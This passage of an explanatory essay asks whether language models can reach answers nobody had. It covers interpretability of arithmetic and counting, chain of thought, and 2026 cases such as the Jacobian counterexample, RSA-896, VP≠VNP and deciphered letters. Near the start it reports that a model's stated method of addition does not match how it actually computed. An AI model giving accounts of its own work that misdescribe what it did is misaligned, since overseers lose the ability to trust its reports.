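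When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training separately shaped how it adds. So a model's explanation of a right answer may not describe how it reached that answer.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't look like sums. One was a table of astronomical observations in which a period began at minute 6. Previous periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. Another was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal was founded was 1959, so the volume's year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted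 1998 instead.

Remembering a line of text would not explain why the model uses the same component for a sum, a table and a citation. The evidence is limited because the copy is not exact and the method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. But the researchers also made the replacement in the original model, and its output changed as they expected.

### How a model counts

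Models have had trouble counting the "r"s in "strawberry", partly because they receive a word as tokens rather than letters, according to *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026). The paper also finds that when a model counts the items in a list, its accuracy depends on what kind of thing the items are. That should make no difference to a method that simply adds one for each item.

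*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The researchers could read the count from a model's internal activity at every depth they checked, most precisely in the early layers. But the part of the model that writes the answer does not use the count in that form. Letting a model reason before answering could raise or lower the number of items it could handle.

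*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also attributes a failure in counting repeated tokens to routing, meaning the right information is in the model but does not reach the output. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) mentions another study, in which models had the correct letter count in their early and middle layers but suppressed it later. In all these cases, a model seems to have done the counting and then output something else. Gekhman and colleagues found a similar pattern with facts that a model never stated.

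### Why a single step is not enough

A language model produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers, each of which works on the results of the layer before it. The number of layers is the same for easy and hard questions, and it limits how many operations the model can do one after another before producing a token.

*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model with only six layers and about 10.6 million parameters. The model added two numbers almost perfectly but got no multi-digit multiplications right. To multiply 983 by 43, for example, it split the numbers into (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3). It handled the small products well, including the zeros, but usually failed when it had to add all the results in one step. Larger numbers could produce as many as nine results to add. The paper concludes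 that six layers are too few for such a sum.

A chain of thought avoids this limit by splitting the sum into steps. The six products are 36,000; 2,700; 3,200; 240; 120; and 9. Adding them one at a time gives running totals of 38,700; 41,900; 42,140; 42,260; and 42,269. Each step adds only two numbers, which even the small model could do. In general, if a model has 100 layers and writes 1,000 tokens before its answer, the answer can depend on up to 100,000 layers of computation in sequence instead of 100.

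A higher reasoning setting can make a model much more accurate at arithmetic. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports how often models got the first 15 significant digits of a result right. OpenAI's GPT-5 did so for 97.8% of multiplications and 91.4% of divisions at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 14.2% and 6.6% at its lowest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less, rising from 20.6% to 42.2% on multiplication. If errors in different digits were independent, GPT-5's multiplication scores would correspond to per-digit accuracy of about 99.85% at the highest setting and 88% at the lowest.

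Even addition becomes unreliable when the numbers are long and the model has to answer directly. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models on 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most of the models were already making errors at 20 digits. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) summarises older studies in which accuracy also drops as digits and carries accumulate, and a small change in the numbers can turn a right answer into a wrong one. All the models scored here date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what the best models could do by the end of 2026.

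Language models can add 20-digit numbers well enough to rule out copying. There are about 8 × 10³⁹ pairs of such numbers, and training text could contain only a tiny fraction of their sums, so a model that gets even one in ten right must be calculating them.

### When predicting takes more than writing

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a 2023 essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains why a model that learns to predict people's writing is not necessarily limited to computing as well as they do. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author can write "1,591, 37, 43" by picking two primes and multiplying them. To predict the number that follows "1,591", a model must factor it, which is harder than multiplying.

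Yudkowsky does not expect a model to manage this with large primes. He uses the example to argue that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Scientists can report their results after doing the experiment, whereas a model predicting the results section has to anticipate them. People may also have spent hours on a passage that the model must predict with a fixed number of layers for each token. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on murder mysteries. A model that can predict the murderer's name when the detective reveals it must have worked out who did it from the clues, whereas the writer may have chosen the murderer first and added the clues afterwards.

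Finzi and colleagues tested the idea with their rows of cells. Rule 30 is easy to apply but, as far as anyone knows, hard to reverse. When models saw the starting row before the later one, they learned to predict the later row as well as is theoretically possible. Models that saw the rows in the opposite order never reached the theoretical limit. In another experiment, they hid *h* cells of the starting row. The computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially with *h*, as expected if the model had to consider all 2ʰ ways of filling in the hidden cells.

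They also trained models on records of chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which can be worked out from the moves. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to infer how the game might have reached it. Models trained on the second format were about as good at chess puzzles as the others, and clearly better at judging how far ahead one side was. Both formats contained the same games, so the extra skill came from having to predict the final position before the moves.

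Yudkowsky goes further and concludes that predicting text is a harder task than being a human. One critic replied that being a human has no ceiling at human ability either, since more intelligent people do better at it, and that Yudkowsky had shown only that being human is not enough to predict all text. Another pointed out that the best possible score on a task reveals little about what a particular system will achieve. These objections are fair, but this section needs only the narrower claim that training goes on rewarding better predictions after a model has matched the people who wrote the text. Whether the model improves further depends on the model and the subject.

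### Conclusions that no author drew

Even a conclusion that follows easily from the training text may be new, because the evidence for it can be spread over many documents. Developers train a large model on roughly ten trillion words, which would take a person more than 60,000 years to read at 300 words a minute without sleep. People collectively had the text, but no one person could have read it all. Logicians use the term "distributed knowledge" for what a group would know if its members shared everything they knew. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there may be no single member who knows all of it.

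Suppose three travellers from the same town each write down where they are and how far they are from home. One is in London, 340 kilometres away, one is in Madrid, 1,050 kilometres away, and one is in Berlin, 880 kilometres away. Each note places the town on a circle around the traveller's location. The circles around London and Madrid cross at two points, and only one of those points, Paris, is 880 kilometres from Berlin. A reader with all three notes and a map can work this out, even if the travellers never name the town and nobody else has seen the notes together.

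Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, describes an experiment of this kind. Researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and known cities. The model could state that the city was Paris and answer further questions about it, without writing out any intermediate steps. Other models, trained only on the results of individual coin flips, could state whether the coin was biased, which no single flip reveals. As Demski notes, people already knew these answers, so the experiment shows how a model could reach a new conclusion but doesn't show that any model has done so.

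Lindsey and colleagues saw a simpler case of joining facts. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was naming the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". The researchers replaced them with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". Somebody has surely written that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, but the same two steps would work for two facts that nobody has ever connected.

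Pooling sources can also make a conclusion more reliable than any one of them. If 101 authors each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. The gain is smaller when authors copy one another. None of this conflicts with the data processing inequality, since the texts together contained the information even though no single author had all of it.

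### New combinations and new explanations

A stronger sceptical position accepts all of this but denies that it is significant, because a model recombines existing ideas, whereas real discoveries require new explanations. People associate this view with the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that knowledge grows when people conjecture explanations and others criticise them. For Deutsch, the details of a good explanation are hard to change without spoiling it. On this view, nobody arrives at such an explanation just by extending patterns in what people have already said.

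A recombination can still be difficult and original. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 words, nearly all of them unwritten and nonsensical. Every proof and every theory is an arrangement of familiar symbols. The objection has force only if it is about whether a model can introduce a concept that its training text lacks.

Andy Masley, a blogger, draws this distinction in reply to people who claim that AI cannot create new knowledge. Masley thinks new knowledge is very easy to create. He asked Claude how many pieces of avocado toast would cost as much as the renovation of Union Station in Washington, DC, and it estimated half a billion, citing sources for the prices. Masley now had good reason to hold an apparently true belief that probably nobody had held before, though he could have reached it just as well with two web searches.

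But Masley suspects that the people he is answering really mean new concepts, and he partly agrees with them about those. He finds it hard to imagine a current model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training text had hinted at them. One reader replied that people did not invent them from nothing either, since the idea developed in pieces over a long time. Both views are hard to test, because almost any concept we could ask about has left traces in the training text.

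As the objection suggests, a model that works entirely with existing concepts may be unable to answer a question that requires concepts nobody has thought of yet. But many questions don't require new ones. The product of two numbers, a counterexample or the name of a city can be new to everyone and still be stated in familiar concepts, so a model doesn't have to invent explanations to give a correct answer that nobody had.

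### Who makes the discovery

Other sceptics give the credit to the people who choose among a model's outputs. In February 2025 the researcher Cole Wyeth claimed that language models had never done anything important, having proved no theorem that anyone cared about and produced no new scientific insight. Later results, including the refutation of the Jacobian conjecture, made that claim out of date. But the replies Demski received when he asked for counterexamples are still useful, because several discuss how much of the work people had done.

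One commenter mentioned that Google's "AI co-scientist" produced five hypotheses about a biological question, one of which matched a result the research team had confirmed but not yet published. Sceptics answered that a system which offers enough hypotheses will eventually offer the right one, but this is a weak objection when there are only five, since picking one of five takes at most 2.3 bits of information. A stronger objection came from someone who found that the team had already published a related result and included it in the material they gave the system, so people may have supplied much of the answer.

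Another example was a mathematics paper that Ghrist, Gould and Lopez wrote with the help of language models. The models suggested an interesting conjecture and found a more elegant proof of it than the mathematicians' own, but they also produced many faulty proofs, and the mathematicians had to pick out the good one. Wyeth was unconvinced, partly because people had proved the result first. The commenter who raised the example thought that the models deserved a share of the credit. A mathematician working alone may also reject four out of five half-formed ideas, and people still count coming up with the ideas as part of the insight.

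Sometimes a program, rather than a person, selects among a model's outputs. DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write millions of programs. Another program scored them and used them as the basis for further attempts. A few of them constructed a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, which showed that a set of that size exists. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring program, so they can claim part of the discovery, but they did not pick the 512 points.

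## Answers that nobody had before a model gave them

In the second half of 2026, people used language models to refute the Jacobian conjecture, to factor a 270-digit number and to prove that two classes of algebraic problems differ. Nobody is known to have had the counterexample, the factors or the proof before. Whether anybody could have found them depends on what it would have taken to find them without a model.

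### A counterexample that fits in a few lines

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. One such map sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²), and another undoes it by sending (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* − *x*²). The Jacobian determinant of a map at a point is the factor by which the map multiplies small areas there, or small volumes in three dimensions, with a minus sign if the map turns shapes into mirror images. For the first map, the determinant is 1 everywhere.

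If the determinant at a point is not zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The Jacobian conjecture was that if the determinant of a polynomial map is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes it everywhere. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, sums this up as the claim that local invertibility implies global invertibility. That is false for maps in general. For example, if a map takes each spot on a spiral car park ramp to its position seen from above, it sends neighbouring spots to different places but spots one floor apart to the same place.

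Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the conjecture in 1939, although *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over ℂⁿ and its Complete Resolution* (2026) traces the exact statement to an 1884 paper by Ludwig Kraus. Mathematicians spent decades trying to prove it, according to a press report that Human Progress quotes. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* dates Claude Fable 5's work to 19 July 2026, during the football World Cup final. Levent Alpöge announced the result in a short social media post. The map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three numbers:

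(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*),

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

At (0, 0, −1/4), every term that contains *x* or *y* as a factor vanishes, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), *xy* is −3/2, so 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2, and *y*² is 9/4. The three outputs are

−1/8 × 13/2 + 9/4 × (−1/2) × (−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4,

−3/2 + 3 × 1/4 × 13/2 + 3 × 9/4 × (−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0,

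2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The point (−1, 3/2, 13/2) has the signs of *x* and *y* reversed. Reversing both signs does not change *xy* or *y*², so the first output is again −1/4. The other two outputs change sign, but they remain 0 because they were already 0. All three points therefore go to (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse would have to send that point back to all three, so the map has no inverse.

The map refutes the conjecture only if its determinant is also constant. To find the determinant at a point, one works out how fast each of the three outputs changes with each of the three inputs. The nine rates form a grid, and the determinant combines them in six products, three of them added and three subtracted. At (0, 0, 0) the rows of the grid are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), which gives −2. At (1, −3/2, 13/2) they are (−9/16, −3/8, −1/8), (3/8, 25/4, 3/4) and (−17/2, −3, −1), and the products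 add up to

(225 + 153 + 9 − 425 − 9 − 81)/64 = −2.

Two points are not enough to show that the determinant is −2 everywhere, but a finite number of points would be. This differs from the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which no number of examples could prove. The formulas allow no power in the determinant higher than *x*⁸, *y*⁷ or *z*². If such a polynomial equals −2 for every combination of nine values of *x*, eight of *y* and three of *z*, it equals −2 everywhere, so 216 calculations would prove it. Expanding the whole expression is quicker, and everything except −2 cancels. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a short program that checks the map. *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that others had already verified the result by the time one London mathematician woke up the next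 morning.

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) points out that adding coordinates and leaving them unchanged turns the same map into a counterexample in every higher dimension. The conjecture is easy to prove in one dimension and still open in two.

### Whether people could have found the map

Patience alone would not have been enough to find a counterexample during those 87 years. Tao explains that for a map of degree seven, the determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and every one of them has to vanish. Its three polynomials have only 360 coefficients between them to adjust, so someone trying coefficients blindly would almost certainly never have found a map that worked.

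A search guided by the right idea is much shorter. According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), Andy Jiang posted a geometric explanation, also found with AI, a day after Alpöge's announcement. The explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A cubic with three different roots splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, so three points can have the same image. Multiplication merges nearby points only where the linear polynomial also divides the quadratic, so the construction leaves out those cases and one more suitably chosen surface. Surprisingly, what remains has the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space, so three unrestricted coordinates can describe it.

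Arno van den Essen, who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wanted to know how someone could have found the example without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) describes a route that needs only very elementary mathematics. He wrote it after seeing the answer, so it doesn't show that anyone would have taken that route, but it does show that mathematicians before 2026 had everything they needed except the idea. If "could have known" includes what someone could have found by having a good idea, then someone could have known the counterexample, though nobody did.

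An OpenAI system also found essentially the same counterexample, which makes a lucky accident less likely. The system worked without web search, so it did not look the map up, although a system trained on text from after July 2026 could have learned the map from that text.

People's contribution to the original discovery is harder to measure. Ramos and colleagues record that Alpöge's announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. When a former student sent van den Essen the counterexample on 20 July, it was not clear how Alpöge had found it, except that he had used the model. People also did a good deal of work afterwards. Gao lists an infinite family of further examples by Gallagher on 20 July and a geometric account by Speyer on 23 July, then gives new maps in four and five dimensions. Gao had the main idea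 for these maps, and Claude helped with the proofs.

### The factors of RSA-896

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. In 2001, RSA Laboratories publicly challenged people to factor a set of numbers, each the product of two primes. One of them, RSA-896, has 896 binary digits (270 decimal digits). In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) gives the number and its two prime factors, each 135 decimal digits long, and states that he factored it with Claude on 19 September 2026.

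A reader can start the check by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, and 919 × 489 = 449,391, so their product must end in 391, as RSA-896 does. A computer can do the whole multiplication in an instant. This check doesn't depend on how Weis got the factors, and his page doesn't describe the method.

The usual software for such numbers does not try one possible factor after another. It looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number. Suppose the number is 1,649. Dividing 41² by it leaves 32, and dividing 43² by it leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is, since 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. As 41 × 43 is 1,763, which leaves 114, the difference

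114² − 80² = (114 − 80) × (114 + 80) = 34 × 194

must be a multiple of 1,649. The common factors of 1,649 with 34 and with 194 are 17 and 97, and 17 × 97 = 1,649.

To factor a 270-digit number, a computer has to find a vast collection of remainders that break down into small primes, and then a combination of them that makes a square. The fastest known method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, does this using larger number systems. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs), and that the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. That is equivalent to about 1,100 GPUs running continuously. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that the computation used idle machines.

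Claude helped write the program that found the factors. Anyone who had run the older software on enough machines would have got the same two primes, because the number has no other prime factors. On a strict view, then, the sieve produced the answer, and the model made the search faster.

The strict view would imply that people haven't factored record numbers either. The record until September 2026 was an 829-bit number that a team including Nadia Heninger factored in 2020, as SciTechDaily reports. Software produced those factors too, and everyone credits the team. If people can factor a number by adapting and running a program, it is hard to deny the model a share of the credit. Weis says he factored the new record number "with Claude", which seems fair. It would still be misleading to say that a language model worked out the factors by continuing text. That would have been far more surprising,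 since a chain of thought would have had to do by itself the computation that took 1,100 GPUs ten days.

RSA-896 was not beyond people either. The usual estimate of the work in factoring *N* with the number field sieve is

exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a number with 896 binary digits takes about seven times as much work to factor as one with 829. A team using seven times as much computing as the 2020 team could have found the factors without a language model. *Is RSA broken?* (2026) describes the year's factoring records as "faster engineering, not a math break".

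Larger numbers on the list are much harder to factor. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that RSA-2048 is about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times as hard to factor as RSA-896, so factoring it on Weis's machines would take nearly a billion years. If a model printed the factors of RSA-2048 tomorrow, it would have given an answer that people could not have found by then with any method they now have. Anyone could still check the answer by multiplying the factors together.

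RSA Laboratories made RSA-896 and its other challenge numbers by multiplying primes on a computer, so someone could have read the factors off a screen at the time. The company says it destroyed the hard drive afterwards, but the factors can still be recovered in principle because the product determines them. Nothing comparable survives from which to work out how many hairs Caesar had.

### The proof that VP and VNP differ

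The permanent of a square table of numbers is found by choosing one number from each row, never using the same column twice, multiplying the chosen numbers, and adding up the products for every possible choice. The determinant uses the same products but subtracts half of them. For a table with the rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the permanent is *ad* + *bc* and the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. If each row is a worker, each column is a job, and each entry is 1 when the worker can do the job and 0 otherwise, the permanent is the number of ways to give each worker a different job they can do.

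The minus signs make the determinant much easier to compute. Adding the first row to the second changes the determinant's formula to *a*(*b* + *d*) − *b*(*a* + *c*), which still equals *ad* − *bc* because the two *ab* terms cancel. In the permanent they add up to an extra 2*ab*. A computer can use such steps to turn all the entries below the diagonal of a table into zeros, which leaves only one product. With 20 rows this takes a few thousand operations, whereas the permanent is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The best known methods for the permanent are faster than adding all of them, but the number of operations still roughly doubles with each extra row.

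In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no method using additions and multiplications avoids this sort of growth. VP is, roughly, the class of polynomials that such methods can compute in polynomially many steps. The determinant is in VP. VNP contains sums of VP polynomials over exponentially many cases, and the permanent is among the hardest members of it. So VP and VNP differ if the permanent is not in VP. (In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and one needs another polynomial.)

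Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture on 23 November 2026. OpenAI released another 3 hours and 47 minutes later, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). For more than forty years, the best lower bound for the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* table had been of the order of *n*² log *n* steps, which is well within a polynomial. Anthropic's paper shows that the number of steps is at least

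2 to the power *c* × (log *n*)^(4/3)

for some constant *c* above zero, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. Aaronson gives the exponent in OpenAI's bound as 5/4 instead of 4/3.

A polynomial *nᵏ* equals 2^(*k* log *n*), with logarithms to base 2, so Anthropic's bound overtakes it once *c*(log *n*)^(1/3) is larger than *k*. If *c* were 1, the bound would overtake *n*¹⁰ only for tables with more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. The theorem describes growth as tables get very large, and it gives no useful estimate for a table with 20 rows.

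The claim covers every possible way of arranging additions and multiplications, including ways nobody has thought of, so only a proof can establish it. Anthropic and OpenAI both supplied Lean versions of their proofs. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's version has about 73,000 lines. OpenAI's has about 440,000, according to 新智元.

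Many experts already believed that VP and VNP differ, although nobody had a proof. A model that printed "they differ" in 2023 would have been right, but its output would have given someone who was 95% sure less than a tenth of a bit of information.

Even if experts strongly believed an answer before it was proved, there is good reason not to count that belief as knowledge, because similar beliefs have turned out to be wrong. One in the same field concerned multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables, which takes about *n* to the power ω steps. The school method shows that ω is at most 3, and it cannot be less than 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls hearing colleagues express extreme confidence over the decades that ω is exactly 2. A day after the VP ≠ VNP proofs, OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. The Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had tried for decades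 to prove, also turned out to be false. These two reversals don't give a failure rate, particularly as surprises attract more attention than confirmations.

According to Faisal, an internal research version of Claude discovered the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the formal version, while Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. People may have been able to find the proof themselves, since the model used published ideas. Computational Complexity describes a variant of a theory by Volker Strassen that divides the problem into two cases. A rank argument deals with one case. Diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book", deals with the other by constructing something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. The proof avoids the advanced geometry that researchers in one well-known programme had expected to need.

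Seventy pages is an ordinary length for a difficult proof, and a person could in principle have written them. Aaronson observes that the two companies' proofs seem to use similar techniques, although their bounds differ. If the systems worked independently, as the short interval suggests, the proof probably didn't depend on one unusual search. Nobody can say how long people would have needed on their own. They had failed for 47 years, so they could not have known the result with the effort they made, but they might well have known it with more effort or a better idea.

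### What reports of discoveries should disclose

In *The Refutability Gap*, computer scientist Elchanan Mossel (January 2026) argues that claims about discoveries by language models often fail a basic test of science, the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that a claim be open to disproof. Outsiders can't search the training text, so they can't disprove the claim that a finding is new. Companies keep updating their models, so an experiment may be impossible to repeat. Without the full conversation, nobody can tell how much the scientists supplied in their prompts. If researchers leave out failed attempts, or don't compare the result with what the same people could have done without AI, readers may overestimate the model.

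Mossel asks for public access to the training algorithm, the training data (with a search tool), the model, and the complete transcript. The 2026 cases meet few of these demands.

| Demand | Jacobian map | RSA-896 | Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training algorithm | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Searchable training data | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Model | Open to users, but not to download | Open to users, but not to download | Internal |
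| Transcript | Not part of the announcement | Not on Weis's page | The paper and the Lean version are not records of the search |

None of this casts doubt on the answers. Anyone can check whether three points have the same image, or whether two primes multiply to RSA-896, without knowing anything about the model. Mossel criticizes the further claims that a model found the answer by reasoning and that the answer was new.

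Dates can partly replace the training data as evidence that an answer is new. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so that version could not have learned the map from Alpöge's post in July. If anyone had published the map earlier as a counterexample, the Jacobian conjecture would not have been open. Still, Mossel points out that a training text may contain a finding in another language or form, which even a search could miss. The conjecture's history makes this worry reasonable. If the statement was in Kraus's 1884 paper for decades while people credited it to Keller, an old geometry paper could also contain an equivalent of the map that no one has recognised.

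The demand for transcripts seems the most useful of the four, and a company can meet it without releasing its model. In August, Anthropic (2026) published detailed transcripts of Claude's work on a result about the Riemann zeta function, along with the paper and the formal proof. The company says the model was sceptical of its finding at first and reached the result after "some encouraging prompts". Readers can judge from the transcripts whether those prompts contained any of the mathematics. For the Jacobian map, a transcript would show how much Alpöge guided the search.

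Only rough comparisons with unaided people exist. The 2020 factoring record is a fairly good comparison for RSA-896, because the method was the same and the extra work is easy to estimate. Van den Essen's reconstruction is weaker evidence because he knew what he was looking for. For VP ≠ VNP, the only comparison is with the decades in which nobody found a proof, when people had neither the computing resources of 2026 nor a reason to use them on this problem.

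Failed attempts matter most for predicting how a model will do on the next question. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that settled 372 major open problems, but its system had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given, according to Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026). If those 372 were all its successes, it had tried more than 3,700. The failures don't make a proof that a checker has accepted any less reliable, but anyone who gave the system another problem of that kind should have expected it to fail about nine times in ten.

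## Lost facts, secret messages and the future

A mathematical answer follows from its premises, so it can still be derived however long people have failed to find it. The contents of a lost letter and the winner of next year's election don't follow from any premises that people already have. A model can only guess at such things unless some trace of the past fact survives, or something that already exists makes one future outcome more likely than another. For secret messages, people can calculate how much a trace reveals.

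### A message that nothing confirms

A one-time pad is a cipher whose random key is as long as the message and is used only once. With the letters numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, the sender adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message and subtracts 26 if the total is above 25. The recipient has the same key and reverses the calculation.

Suppose somebody finds the ciphertext EQNVZ. Under the key XMCKL, it decrypts to HELLO. The first letter is E − X = 4 − 23 = −19, and adding 26 gives 7, which is H. Under the key TQURI, the same ciphertext decrypts to LATER. Every other five-letter string also has exactly one key that produces it, so all 26⁵ = 11,881,376 strings fit the ciphertext equally well.

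A model that prints "HELLO" may be right, and it is more likely to be right than one that prints "QXZJV", because people send greetings more often than gibberish. But seeing the ciphertext doesn't improve its chances. If a tenth of the sender's five-letter messages were HELLO, the probability is one tenth both before and after anyone reads EQNVZ, because every five-letter message was equally likely to be encrypted as EQNVZ. By the data processing inequality, no amount of computing on the ciphertext can change this. If the sender and recipient burn their keys and die without telling anyone the message, it is lost, like the number of hairs on Caesar's head.

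The protection fails if the sender uses the key again. Suppose a second message, encrypted with the same key, reads TATVO. Decrypting it with XMCKL gives WORLD, while TQURI gives AKZEG, so LATER looks wrong. If English has about 10,000 five-letter words, the key implied by a wrong guess at the first message has only about a 1 in 1,200 chance of turning the second into a word. About eight wrong pairs of words would therefore remain, and a third message under the same key would probably rule them out.

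### Why a longer message confirms its own solution

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another throughout the message, so every A might become Q. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, ways to rearrange the alphabet. Specifying one takes about 88 bits of information, however long the message is.

In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed how to estimate the length at which such a message has only one sensible solution. A random letter carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. A letter of English carries only about 1.5 bits, because the letters before it make some continuations much likelier than others. The difference of 3.2 bits is called redundancy. It means that a random string of *n* letters has a chance of only about 2^(−3.2*n*) of being sensible English. If each wrong key turns the ciphertext into something like a random string, the expected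 number of wrong keys that give sensible English is

2⁸⁸ × 2^(−3.2*n*) = 2^(88 − 3.2*n*).

This falls to 1 when *n* is 88/3.2, or about 28 letters, which is the cipher's unicity distance. At 20 letters, the formula gives about 17 million wrong keys, though many of them differ only in letters that the message doesn't use. At 40 letters, the chance that even one wrong key works is about one in a trillion. These figures don't measure how hard it is to find the right key, and they are rough because wrong keys don't produce truly random strings.

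With a one-time pad, every extra letter adds 4.7 bits of key and only 3.2 bits of redundancy, so a longer message has more sensible readings. A 28-letter message has about 4 trillion. But with a substitution cipher, someone who finds a key that turns 200 letters into sensible English can be almost sure of the message without asking the sender. Anyone else can check the answer by applying the key and reading the result.

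### Letters that AI models decoded in 2026

In March 1809 Napoleon told his stepson Eugène to write to General Marmont, whose troops were cut off in Dalmatia, and explain in cipher where the French and allied armies stood. A letter that appears to be this one survives as a single picture in a 1969 journal, without its key. Carter Church, an AI engineer who had never broken a cipher before, describes in *Breaking the Marmont Cipher, 1809* (2026) how GPT-6 Astra deciphered it in about six hours.

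The letter has 1,300 units of cipher and 155 different signs. Common letters of the alphabet have several signs each, so counting how often a sign occurs reveals little. A French historian had already published the values of 33 signs, which covered a third of the text. The model transcribed the picture, then searched for the remaining values by trying out letters and scoring each attempt by how closely its letter sequences matched those in Hugo, Dumas and Marmont's own memoirs. Some signs repeatedly interrupted otherwise good French, and 29 of these turned out to stand for whole words, such as *vous* and *général*.

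In *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, Church told Live Science that a wrong key had essentially no chance of producing coherent text that also fitted the history. Shannon's method supports this. If each of the 122 unknown signs could have been any letter or any of 1,000 common words, identifying them all would take about 1,220 bits. Assuming French is about as redundant as English, roughly 380 units of cipher would supply that many bits, and the letter has more than three times as many units.

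That is good evidence for the reading as a whole, but weaker evidence for each word. Church kept a value only if it improved the French everywhere the sign occurred, which is a demanding test for a sign that occurs twenty times. If a sign occurs only once, several words may fit, and the published one may be merely plausible.

A papal letter of 1542 raises this problem even where the key is right. Its cipher is an unbroken run of digits in which 73 can be read as a single code for *d*, or as 7 and 3, which mean *n* and *m*. In *The Farnese letter*, Klee (2026) chose between such readings with a very small language model, trained on about 4.9 million letters of mostly Italian prose to predict each letter from the previous four. The model favors likely Italian, which is useful where the digits are legible. At the 44 positions where the transcriber could not read the digit, it could supply a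 word that Cardinal Farnese never wrote. A large language model increases this risk because it can fill almost any gap with fluent prose.

Other solutions followed within weeks. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told the news agency AFP that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September. Netzwoche's *Von Nazi-Spionen bis zum Zodiac-Killer* (2026) describes five messages that a German agent, Walter Koehler, sent from the United States in February 1944. Eren Bozbulut, a 22-year-old security researcher, and several AI models worked out that the key came from passages in an 1893 Dutch prayer book. If Koehler had instead used a key of random letters, each used only once and then destroyed, nobody could have recovered the messages from the ciphertext.

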